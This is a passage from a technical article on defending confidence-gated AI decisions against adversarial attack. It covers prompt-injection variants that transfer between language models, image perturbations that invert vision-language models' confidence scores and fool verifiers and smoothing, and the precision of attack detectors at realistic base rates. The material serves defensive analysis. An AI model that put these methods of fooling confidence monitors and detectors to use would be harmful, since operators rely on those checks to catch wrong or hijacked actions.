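Hu and colleagues took the variants they had found against Jev and sent them to eight open models, with no further search. The variants flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of each model's correct decisions. An attacker can therefore prepare text on one model and use it on another, and an operator can't assume that an unusual model is safe because nobody has studied it. Results on harmless rewordings are also a poor guide to how a model will perform under attack. Open-Jev-9B was the most consistent model in a separate test of such rewordings, but the variants flipped 45.5% of its correct decisions.

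Models with similar flip rates can differ greatly in how many wrong actions pass the gate. Decider-4B lost 51.0% of its correct decisions and Kev-4B lost 41.7%. Decider-4B's confidence stayed high, with coverage of 78.5% and selective risk of 42.5% at a threshold of 0.8, so a third of the attacked requests ended in a wrong action. Kev-4B's coverage dropped to 51.0% and its selective risk was only 4.8%, so 2.5% of the requests ended in a wrong action.

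With Kev-4B, the attack mostly creates work for reviewers. At the costs above, an attacked request costs 1.7 on average with Kev-4B and 16.9 with Decider-4B, and Kev-4B is cheaper if a wrong action costs at least about as much as a review. This assumes the reviewers can keep up. Kev-4B sends them 49% of the attacked requests, against 21.5% for Decider-4B, so it's the better target for an attacker who wants to flood the review queue. It might also do worse against attacks developed on Kev-4B itself.

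As an example, Hu and colleagues allowed at most 10% wrong actions and required at least 60% coverage. Of the nine models, only CLM v0.1 met both limits, and it answered just 51.3% of the unaltered questions correctly. The gate test covers only decisions that a model got right with high confidence before the attack. A weak model may have few of those, and they may be the easiest ones. A gate's robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the model's ordinary accuracy and coverage.

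Additional training didn't help in the two cases where Hu and colleagues could compare models with and without it. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at better calibration left one model's loss unchanged at 45.7%. A second model that also learned to reason before answering did 2.6 points worse, entirely because it followed inserted commands more often.

### From attacked requests to all traffic

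All of these rates describe attacked requests. Let a be the share of requests that somebody has attacked, e the share of ordinary requests that end in a wrong action, and c and r the coverage and selective risk under attack. The share of all requests that end in a wrong action is then

$$(1-a)\,e + a\,c\,r$$

Suppose e is 0.5%. If 1% of the traffic comes from attackers who use a mixture of methods like the benchmark's, the rate of wrong actions rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. If 10% comes from such attackers, the rate rises to 1.8%, or to 4.6% if they all use the command to ignore the task. An operator can take c and r from a benchmark but has to estimate a from their own traffic.

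### Holding the answer fixed

JevAdvBench leaves out requests that the model already gets wrong, where an attacker needs to change only the confidence. The second audit covers such attacks by searching for the lowest and highest confidence that an attacker can produce for each input without changing the answer. It then checks whether right answers still score above wrong ones.

The idea goes back at least to Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack, ACE, lowers an image classifier's confidence in its right answers and raises its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any predicted classes. Small changes in confidence are enough to do harm. If a misclassified picture ends up with a higher confidence score than one correctly classified picture, the operator can no longer reject the mistake without rejecting the correct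 picture too.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACE defeated softmax confidence, ensembles, repeated runs with dropout, and a network designed to reject inputs it is likely to get wrong. Repeated dropout runs are therefore not a reliable way to detect an attack.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how such attacks affect calibration. Before the attacks, one of their classifiers was right on 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images and had an expected calibration error of 5.2%. A black-box attack designed to lower confidence on every image reduced average confidence from 0.92 to 0.47 and raised the calibration error to 54.0%. Lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones produced a calibration error of 60.6% and took a median of about 42 requests per image.

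That combined attack has a theoretical limit. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. At worst, the wrong answers all have confidence 1, a gap of 1 from their accuracy of zero, and the right answers all have the lowest confidence a winning class can have, 1/K. The calibration error is then

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

which is 0.99 for this classifier. Obadinma and colleagues put the difference from the measured 0.61 down to the limited number of steps they allowed the attack.

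However, calibration error can fail to show that a gate is letting wrong answers through. When the attack only raised confidence, average confidence reached 0.996, so nearly every wrong answer would pass a typical threshold. Calibration error was still only 12.4%, because most of the classifier's high-confidence answers were correct. On four of the other five combinations of model and dataset, the same attack lowered calibration error. An audit of a gate should therefore measure how many wrong answers pass.

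Lowering confidence also took far fewer requests than raising it. Starting from images with a confidence of about 0.9, Obadinma and colleagues needed a median of 6 requests to lower it by ten points and 31 to raise it by ten. On a vision transformer, a second type of network, the figures were 9 and 884. Flooding the reviewers may therefore be the easier attack for someone who can only send inputs and see outputs.

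Detectors built for ordinary attacks were less reliable against some of these changes. One detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 1.00 for a standard black-box attack to 0.52 for that attack's confidence-raising version, though it was 0.94 for a white-box version. Averaging two different networks gave limited protection. An attack built to lower one network's confidence reduced the pair's average from 0.92 to between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on the method.

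### Seven scores turned upside down

ACE and the calibration attacks targeted classifiers, which output a single label. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the audit on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. They changed each colour value in the image by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. After each attack they had the model generate its answer again, and they accepted the image only if the new answer matched the original character for character. By one standard measure of perceptual difference, the changes were about as large as those from trimming two pixels off an image and resizing it. A person could see them on close inspection in a minority of images.

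The audit covered four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about images (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE). For each combination of model and question set, the researchers used 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it answered wrongly. They tested seven confidence scores. One uses the probability of the words in the answer. Two come from probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Two measure how stable the answer is under small internal disturbances, and the last two combine such signals.

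On clean images, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83. Under attack by someone who knew which answers were right, the median was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations, which means that wrong answers almost always scored higher than right ones. Of the 84 individual results under attack, 83 were below chance, and the other was 0.52. The operator can't fix this by inverting the score, because higher scores still tend to go with right answers on clean images.

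An exact piece of arithmetic accounts for the exception. The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. In some of these pairs the two answers have the same wording (with yes-or-no questions, this happens about half the time), and in the others the wording differs. If w is the share of pairs with the same wording, the AUROC under attack is

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

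The exception was Molmo2-4B on POPE, where w was 0.525 and the two terms were 0.567 and 0.467, which gives 0.52. The attack couldn't move this score far enough to mix up right and wrong answers with the same wording, and such pairs made up half the total. On the same questions, InternVL3.5-2B had almost the same w, but both terms were 0.002. Even Molmo2-4B's result shows only weak protection, because its margin of error includes chance.

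The assumption that an attacker knows which answers are right is realistic for his own case, because someone who submits a false claim knows that it is false. Ruining the ranking across a stream of other people's images is harder, because he would need to reach those images and know the truth about each.

For that situation, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an attacker who uses the model's own clean confidence as a guide, pushing high scores down and low scores up. They tested this on the two probes, the only scores for which they had separate data to decide what counts as high. The AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is below chance every time but far from complete reversal. For comparison, reversing the clean ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20. The better a score is on ordinary inputs, the better an attacker can use it to choose which answers to push down.

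Checking that a model's outputs look normal does not guarantee that its confidence is sound. An attack can leave the answer identical, with the same top word at each position, while changing the probabilities of all the other words. To test whether the attack depended on such changes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited how far the full set of probabilities could move (to 0.2 nats, a unit of difference between distributions) and repeated the attack on the two probes. On average, 62% of the fall in AUROC remained for one probe and 69% for the other. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, random samples of output under attack differed from clean samples no more than clean samples differ from each other, yet between 83% and 93% of the fall remained for the first probe. With a limit four times tighter, AUROC on the other three models mostly returned to around chance or better.

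### A gate that is worse than none

To see how this affects decisions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate from one of the combined scores. They set its threshold on clean images so that 10% of wrong answers passed, and kept the same threshold under attack. Then they adjusted the results to each model's natural error rate. The following figures show the accuracy of the accepted answers on POPE. One attack targeted a different score of the same model, its word probabilities, and the other targeted the gate's own score.

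| Model | No gate | Gate, clean images | Gate, attack on another score | Gate, attack on its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.8% | 96.4% | 72.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.5% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 43.7% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |

The attack doesn't change the answers, so accepting all of them gives the same accuracy with or without it. The gate did worse than accepting every answer in eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set when the attack targeted another score, and in all twelve when it targeted the gate's own score. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which score the operator uses, although knowing it helps a lot.

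By a rough count from the published rates, InternVL3.5-2B gets about 895 of every thousand decisions right and 105 wrong. On clean images, the gate passes about 260 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Under the attack on another score, it passes about 180 right answers and 95 wrong ones. The operator therefore carries out nearly as many wrong actions as with no gate, and still has to review more than 700 decisions. Coverage hardly changes, from about 27% to about 27.5%, so the operator would not notice the attack from the length of the review queue or the model's overall accuracy. Under the text attacks on Jev, by contrast, coverage fell by two fifths, which an operator could notice if enough of the traffic were hostile.

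Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Under attack, the accuracy of accepted answers fell at all three settings, which let through between 10% and 53% of the wrong answers on clean images. It fell least at the loosest setting, where the gate rejected few answers anyway.

The researchers also trained new probes on attacked images, at several strengths. None was both useful on clean images and reliable under attack. On POPE with Gemma, the least hardened probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. The most hardened probe reached 0.39 under attack, but its AUROC on clean images fell to 0.63. The best result under attack in any combination was 0.54, just below the minimum of 0.55 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers left the model itself unchanged, so the result doesn't rule out that retraining the whole model could work.

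### A second model as the judge

An operator could instead use a separately trained verifier model to check whether the answer is right, given the image, the question and the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairings of an answering model with a verifier. They gave the attacker full access to the answering model throughout and increasing access to the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Average AUROC of the verifier |
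|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None | 0.57 |
| Sees its decisions | 0.60 |
| Sees its scores | 0.48 |
| Can read its internals | 0.29 |

When the attacker had no access to the verifier, his images damaged it only moderately, while the answering model's own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. The small rise when he could see decisions is within the margin of error. Once he could see the verifier's scores, 600 requests per image were enough to push its AUROC below chance. That AUROC would probably have been even lower without a technical flaw that weakened the attack on three of the pairings. Excluding those three, the average was 0.22.

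This is less reassuring than the upper half of the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the verifiers were mediocre even on clean images, where their 0.66 was below the medians of 0.72 to 0.83 for the scores inside the answering models. Second, an attacker who saw only decisions could still flip the verifier's verdict on about half of the items. The attacker failed on items where the verifier had started far from its decision boundary. On the strongest pairing, the average distance was 0.34 for those items, compared with 0.05 for the flipped ones.

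An operator can measure that distance before any attack, so he could let the verifier approve only cases far from its boundary. He should also keep the verifier's scores private and limit how often anyone can submit variations of the same input. None of these measures helps against an attacker who can read the verifier's internals.

### Compression, smoothing and long answers

Many services recompress the images they receive, which destroys some of the fine detail these attacks rely on. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that between 38% and 76% of the attacker's range (the distance between the lowest and highest score he could produce) survived JPEG compression at quality 50, depending on the model and question set. The compression also changed between 3% and 36% of the model's answers. They didn't test an attacker who prepares for compression, so these figures are the best case for the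 defender.

Randomised smoothing, which averages the score over copies of the image with random noise added, shows how misleading such a case can be. On GQA with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a smoothed probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on clean images and 0.78 on images prepared against the unsmoothed probe, so smoothing seemed to work. When the attacker took the noise into account, the AUROC fell to 0.20. It was 0.20 or lower in every setting where the researchers tested this attack, though they ran it on only two of the four models.

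The attack had mixed results on longer answers. The researchers prompted three of the models to reason before answering, and their answers were typically 77 to 97 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The fourth, Molmo2-4B, tends to write longer answers without such prompting. Keeping text this long identical severely constrains the attack, and only about 3% of its steps did so. The probes still fell below chance on Gemma-3-12B and Molmo2-4B, from 0.60–0.68 to 0.38–0.43. On InternVL3.5-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B they stayed above chance, falling only from 0.62–0.70 to 0.58–0.62.

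Neither model size nor typical answer length accounts for the difference, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues have no explanation for it. An operator whose system writes long answers would therefore have to test their own model. Word probabilities would be a poor choice in any case, because their AUROC for long answers was at most 0.63 even on clean images and fell below chance on all four models under attack.

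The attack on images is harder to carry out than the attack on text, because the attacker needs the answering model's internals and a separate calculation for each image. Images prepared against one model reduced that model's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but reduced other models' AUROC by at most about 0.05. A single pattern applied to every image had no more effect than random noise. Operators who run an openly published model are therefore the most exposed, because the attacker can download an exact copy. Keeping a model private does not fully protect it if the service returns its scores, since the black-box attacks on image classifiers needed only a few dozen requests per image.

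## Estimating how likely it is that an input was attacked

A gate decides about one input at a time, so it needs the attack likelihood of each one. Call it π. Let c now stand for the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and a for its accuracy on attacked ones (the previous section used these letters for other quantities). Every input is either ordinary or attacked, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\pi)\,c + \pi\,a$$

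Suppose the model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 5% of attacked ones (a = 0.05). If the probability π that an input was attacked is 0.1, the probability that an answer is right is 0.86. If π is 0.5, it is 0.50. The 5% figure is pessimistic but plausible. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the command to ignore the task left Jev right on only 8% of the decisions it otherwise got right.

The operator rarely needs an exact value of π. If a wrong action is 10 times as bad as a review, Chow's rule sets the threshold for P(correct) at 0.90. With the accuracies above, P(correct) stays above 0.90 as long as π is below 5.6%, so the operator only needs to know whether an input's π is above or below 5.6%.

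### What an alarm is worth

The usual evidence about π comes from a detector, a program that raises an alarm when an input looks altered. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. The chance that a flagged input was attacked depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, the share of all inputs that attackers have altered, so it generally isn't 90%.

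Take 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacked. The detector flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, so π after an alarm is 0.018. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

$$\pi = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

| Share of inputs attacked | π after an alarm | P(correct) after an alarm | π without an alarm | P(correct) without an alarm |
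|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.93 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.012 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the same alarm should stop the action if one input in ten is attacked, but the system can ignore it if only one in 1,000 is.

Recent tests on real detectors show the same fall in precision, the share of alarms that are real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that examine the record of an AI agent's steps for signs that somebody has taken control of the agent. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every real one, when its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of the records were attacked. With one record in 1,000 attacked, its estimated precision was 0.4%.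 Only one detector in the main comparison, which was based on word frequencies, kept its precision above 50% at the 2% rate.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives precision at several base rates for detectors of prompt injection, the insertion of commands into text that a language model will read. The better of two trained detectors had a precision of 89.3% when one text in 10 was an injection, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000. All three figures imply that its alarm is about 75 times as probable on an injection as on harmless text. This likelihood ratio, d/f, is 18 for the detector in the worked example. A buyer should ask a vendor for the detection and false-alarm rates, because a precision figure holds only for the mix of inputs on which the vendor measured it.

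A precision of 7% can still be useful. With the accuracies above, π = 0.07 lowers P(correct) to 0.887, just under the threshold of 0.90, so the gate should send the flagged input to a person even though 93% of such alarms are false. False alarms do more harm when a service blocks flagged inputs outright. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that a popular detector, at its default threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, and concludes that hardly any provider would want to block that much legitimate use. An operator who only sends flagged inputs for review might accept that false-alarm rate.

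The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but it may be weak. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies cases where a detector assigns a low probability of attack to an input that was attacked, and the rest of the system treats that probability as strong evidence of safety. The detector in the PromptShield example misses 77.2% of attacks and raises no alarm on 97% of harmless inputs. If one input in ten is attacked, the absence of an alarm lowers π only from 0.10 to 0.08. P(correct) is then 0.88, and the gate should not act on any input, flagged or not. With the 90% detector, the absence of an alarm would have lowered π to 0.012.

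### When alarms and mistakes go together

The P(correct) columns in the table use the same c and a whether or not the detector has raised an alarm. This assumes that once we know whether an input is attacked, the alarm gives no further information about whether the answer is right. This assumption, called conditional independence, can be badly wrong.

Suppose the detector flags 3% of the ordinary inputs that the model gets right and 43% of those it gets wrong. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, because 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.43 = 0.05. But the model is right on only 57% of the flagged ordinary inputs. At one attack in 1,000, P(correct) after an alarm is 0.56 instead of 0.93. The operator who ignored the alarm because attacks are rare would have made a serious mistake, even though hardly any of the flagged inputs were attacked.

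The invented 43% is extreme, but false alarms do cluster on difficult inputs. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary records and 38.7% of deliberately difficult harmless ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* doesn't establish that the agents made more mistakes on the difficult records, but an operator shouldn't assume that they didn't. With its threshold set to catch 80% of successful attacks, the same detector flagged only 21.8% of failed attacks. An alarm on an attacked input therefore suggests that the attack worked, so *a* should be lower after an alarm than before it.

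Sometimes the attacks a detector misses are the ones a confidence threshold is more likely to stop, which helps the defender. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) attached a detector to the later layers of image classifiers. They found that attacked images with high confidence in the wrong answer produced more abnormal activity in those layers and were easier to detect. The attacks that escaped tended to be those that had only just changed the answer, and a confidence threshold is more likely to stop these. In that case, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the share of attacked inputs that pass the threshold would overstate the risk that an attack gets past both.

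The remedy is to estimate the accuracies separately for flagged and unflagged inputs:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{alarm}) = (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{alarm}} + \pi\,a_{\text{alarm}}$$

This version needs no independence assumption. The first accuracy is easy to measure, because people can check the false alarms in any log of ordinary traffic. Measuring the second requires examples of attacked inputs, and the result holds only for similar attacks.

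### Working back to the original input

Another approach is to model what the attacker would have done, without using a detector. When a message x' arrives, a spam filter trained on untouched mail estimates p(y | X = x'), the probability of each class y if the original message X was also x'. But a spammer may have changed a different message into x', so the filter needs p(y | X' = x'), where X' is the message as it arrives.

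Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and a flagged word occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Legitimate messages without the word make up 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all mail, and spam without it makes up 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. If a message arrives without the word, the filter's confidence that it is legitimate is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

Now suppose that spammers disguise the word in half of the spam that contains it. Another 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16% of all mail then arrives without the word, and all of it is spam. The confidence that a message without the word is legitimate falls to 0.54/0.78, or 0.69, even though the message itself hasn't changed.

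The mixture identity gives the same number. The probability that somebody disguised this message is 0.16/0.78 = 0.205. The label "legitimate" is right with probability 0.87 if nobody disguised the message and certainly wrong if somebody did, so P(correct) = 0.795 × 0.87 + 0.205 × 0 = 0.69.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, turn this reasoning into a general method based on adversarial risk analysis, a way of making decisions against an opponent whose aims and beliefs are uncertain. For spam, the method adds up all the originals x that the attacker might have turned into x':

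$$P(\text{spam} \mid X'=x') \;\propto\; P(\text{spam}) \sum_{x} P(x \to x' \mid x, \text{spam})\, P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The first factor in each term of the sum is the probability that a spammer holding x would change it into x'. The example has two possible originals: one without the word, which the spammer leaves alone, and one with the word, which he disguises half the time. The sum is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Legitimate mail needs no sum because the method assumes nobody tampers with it.

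Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, extended the method to several classes and to classifiers that estimate p(y | x) directly, without a model of what each class looks like. They average the classifier's ordinary answer over the possible originals, weighting each by its probability given what arrived:

$$p(y \mid X'=x') \approx \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid x')$$

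On the spam example, this gives 0.72 instead of the correct 0.69. The ordinary filter gives a message containing the flagged word a 16% chance of being legitimate, and the average applies that figure to disguised messages too. Their true chance is zero, because only spammers disguise the word. The shortcut is exact only if, given the original input, the decision to alter it doesn't depend on its class. The error grows with the share of innocent messages that resemble the attacker's originals.

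### Simulating the attacker

The method needs the probability that a spammer would make each change, which logs of clean mail don't contain. Naveiro and colleagues obtain it by simulating the spammer's decision. The spammer gains if the message gets through and loses if the filter catches it, and each change lowers the value of the outcome to him. He estimates how likely the filter is to catch each version and picks the one with the highest expected value.

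The defender doesn't know the spammer's gains, costs, appetite for risk or beliefs about the filter, so the program draws them at random from ranges she considers plausible. It creates, say, 1,000 imaginary spammers this way and works out the best change for each. If 500 of them would turn x into x', the estimated probability of that change is 0.5. The spammer's beliefs are the hardest to estimate because they depend on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step and centre his beliefs on the defender's own estimate.

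They tested the method, called ACRA, on 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The attacker could add one innocent word to each spam message. Under this attack, an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which treats the words as independent within each class, classified 76.1% of the mail correctly and missed half of the spam. ACRA got 91.9% right and missed 17.7%. The advantage held on three mail collections when the attacker could add two words:

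| Mail collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

In the one-word tests, ACRA did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on the same mail before the attack. Part of the reason is ACRA's assumption that spammers alter nearly all their messages. Under that assumption, mail that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be legitimate, so ACRA raises fewer false alarms. The worked example shows the same effect. Without disguises, a message containing the flagged word is spam with probability 0.84. If spammers disguise half of their messages, the probability drops to 0.73, and if they disguise all of them, any message with the word must be legitimate. A spammer who changed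 nothing would then get through, so this part of the gain depends on attackers behaving as assumed.

Gallego and colleagues compared modelling the attacker with merely allowing for changes to the input. They classified programs as trojans, adware, viruses or benign software using 76 yes-or-no features. An ordinary classifier was right on 68% of the unaltered files, but on 52% after the attacker had changed at most one feature of each malicious file. Accuracy stayed at 52% when they treated every file one feature away as equally likely to be the original, but rose to 66% when they simulated the attacker.

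Gallego and colleagues find the likely originals of a received file by trial and error. Their program draws a file from a model of clean data and then draws a class for it. If the class is malicious, the program simulates the attacker's best change. It keeps the original only if the result resembles the received file, comparing just the 12 most informative features because exact matches would be too rare. Five retained originals were enough to beat the ordinary classifier.

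These experiments measured accuracy against simulated attackers whose typical values matched the defender's assumptions. They didn't test whether the corrected confidence scores are calibrated, and a gate depends on that calibration.

The computation also grows quickly. A spammer who can change any of n words has 2ⁿ possible versions of each message, so Naveiro and colleagues limit the spammer to one or two insertions and examine only a sample of the possible originals. Accuracy was 90.5% when they examined half of the originals and 84.1% when they examined a tenth. Searching through possible originals is infeasible for images, so Gallego and colleagues train the classifier on simulated attacks, choosing the size and number of attack steps at random, and then use it without any search. On handwritten digits, this made a small network substantially more robust to two kinds of attack. But a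 network trained this way returns only an answer and a confidence, not a value of π.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) combine both strategies in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They describe the attacker as a noisy channel that turns x into x' with some probability. The channel can mix several attacks, each with its own prior. To protect a model already in use, they weight every training example by the probability that the channel would have turned it into the input received, then average the model's answers using those weights. This requires the whole training set and a formula for the channel, and no such formula exists for attacks that search step by step. They add that the earlier trial-and-error sampling scales poorly as the number of features grows. For now, adversarial risk analysis suits inputs with a modest number of features and a short list of plausible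 changes, such as the fields of a payment or an insurance claim.

### What detectors measure

For images and free text, an operator usually has to estimate π with a detector. Most detectors of altered images measure how unusual the network's internal activations are, how close the input is to a decision boundary, or how stable the answer is under harmless changes to the input.

Methods in the first group compare the network's internal features for an input with those for ordinary inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from a class's average features, scaled by how much those features normally vary. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates in how many directions an input's nearest neighbours spread out. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), a newer feature-based detector matched or beat both measures in simpler settings,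 such as CIFAR-10 images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Boughdiri and colleagues warn that the two older measures often get worse on deeper networks and more complex images.

Lu and colleagues reduce the features to a pattern of units that are on or off, and compare it with stored examples. Their detector handled kinds of attack missing from its training data better than an earlier detector that used the exact feature values. They suggest that the coarse pattern leaves out irrelevant detail.

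The distance to the decision boundary is how far an input must move before the answer changes. An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds leaves the image just across the boundary, so a short distance is suspicious. However, many difficult images that were never attacked are also close to the boundary, and an attacker who wants high confidence will push the image well past it. The distance is also a poor guide to how easily an image can be attacked. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (Nayak, Rawal et al., 2022) found that images at similar distances needed very different numbers of attack steps.

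Nayak and colleagues therefore combined the distance with a measure of how much the model relies on fine detail. To measure this reliance, they remove the finest detail from the image in stages and record when the model's answer changes. The combined score had better precision than either measure alone at picking out inputs for a person to check. But it estimates how vulnerable an input is, not whether somebody has attacked it. In the mixture identity, the score would be more useful for estimating c and a for a particular input than for estimating π.

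The third group checks whether small changes to an image alter the model's output, as they do for many attacked images. Boughdiri and colleagues make ten copies of each image, each altered slightly, for example by blur, a flip or JPEG compression. They record how often the label changes, how far the predictions disagree, how similar the model's internal features remain and how uncertain the predictions are. Their full system, AEGIS, combines these measures with a separate filter trained to recognise particular attacks. Its AUROC was 96.1% for the fast gradient sign method, 91.0% for printed-style patches and 88.3% for geometric changes such as rotation. The average of the three was 91.8%, which fell to 89.7% on larger images.

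The filter alone caught 89.6% of attacked images and rejected 3.8% of clean ones, rates close to those of the detector in the worked example. Its reported precision was 93.4%, but the final test set contained five attacked images for every clean one. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, the same rates would give a precision of 2.3%. The filter had also trained on the five kinds of attack used in the test, and Boughdiri and colleagues say that attacks adapted to the defence remain a risk.

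GuardAI, a European research project, announced in 2026 that a related method, C-EDL, had cut coverage on attacked inputs by up to 90%. That figure is the best result the project reported, and anyone designing a gate would also need to know how many ordinary inputs the method rejects.

Detectors for text use similar ideas. *PVDetector* (2026) compares several detectors, including one that measures how improbable the text is to a language model, several classifiers trained on known injections, and one that alters the text and checks whether the response changes. Classifiers can rely too much on particular words. In *PIDS-Bench*, the strongest signs of injection for a simple word-based detector included "tool", "internal", "system" and "guidelines". These words would also be common in honest support tickets, so the false-alarm rate on such tickets could be far above the average.

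*BASIS* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of injections on every model and task it covers. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word influences the others. A rival method asks the model to repeat a known answer and treats failure as a sign of injection. It was close to chance on one family of models, which returned the known answer whether or not the text contained an injection. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector's rates will be the same on another model.

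Even with an almost perfect detector, an operator needs to know the false-alarm rate precisely. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the alarms false. *PVDetector* set each adjustable threshold so that at most one of 100 harmless requests raised an alarm. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 4%, which would make the likelihood ratio a quarter of what a 1% rate gives. An operator who relies on the alarm to calculate π should measure the rate on thousands of harmless inputs from the system's own traffic.

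The test inputs must also take the form that attackers use. *Confidently Wrong* treats an injection hidden in a document as one unit with the document around it. Testing the injected command alone would measure something else.

### When the attacker responds

The base rate changes as attackers respond to results. An attacker who finds that a service approves fraudulent claims will send more of them, and one who keeps failing may stop or wait. A yearly average of one attack in 1,000 inputs can include an afternoon when half of the inputs are hostile. On that afternoon, π should be 0.95 after an alarm from the 90% detector, but the gate would still use 0.018, which is based on the yearly average. A critic of this approach could say that a probability based on such a prior is false precision.

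Adversarial risk analysis offers a partial answer because it estimates the chance of an attack from the attacker's incentives instead of past frequencies. If the defender changes the filter, she can run the simulation again. Naveiro and colleagues also tested their method, ACRA, against attackers whose beliefs about being caught differed from those the defender had assumed. Its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout, and it did better than a version that took the attacker's beliefs as known. When the attacker behaved as assumed, allowing for too much uncertainty made ACRA slightly worse. The tests varied only the attacker's beliefs and didn't include an attacker who had a new goal or made a kind of change missing from the defender's list.

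The operator can also watch the alarm rate. With base rate b, the expected share of inputs that raise an alarm is f + b(d − f), so

$$b = \frac{\text{alarm rate} - f}{d - f}$$

If alarms from the 90% detector rise from 5% of inputs to 13.5%, the estimated base rate of attacks is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or one in ten. This method can detect a large wave of attacks but not a small change. An increase from one attack in 1,000 inputs to one in 100 raises the alarm rate only from 5.1% to 5.9%, and distinguishing that from chance would take several thousand inputs.

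A more robust approach is to try a range of priors and check whether the decision changes. For example, an operator might believe only that between 0.1% and 10% of inputs are attacked. Without an alarm, P(correct) is between 0.94 and 0.95, so a gate with a threshold of 0.90 can act if the true rate is anywhere in that range. After an alarm, P(correct) is between 0.35 and 0.93, so the decision depends on the true rate and the safe choice is a review.

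Caution adds little to the expected loss in this example. If the true rate is one in 1,000, reviewing every flagged input instead of acting on it adds a loss of 0.017 per input received, on a scale where one review counts as 1. If the true rate is one in ten, acting on flagged inputs instead of reviewing them adds 0.74, about forty times as much. Averaging over the range of rates wouldn't give the same protection, because for a single input, a spread of possible base rates has the same effect as its mean. The average would again hide the afternoon when half of the inputs are hostile.

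The range also has to cover the detector's performance, because an attacker can switch to a method that the detector usually misses. With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the gate can act on unflagged inputs as long as fewer than about 36% of all inputs are attacked, and few operators will doubt that their attack rate is below that. With the rates in the *PromptShield* example, 22.8% detection and 3% false alarms, the limit drops to about 7%. Attacks below that limit would raise the alarm rate by less than one and a half percentage points.

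## Checking a detection against other sensors

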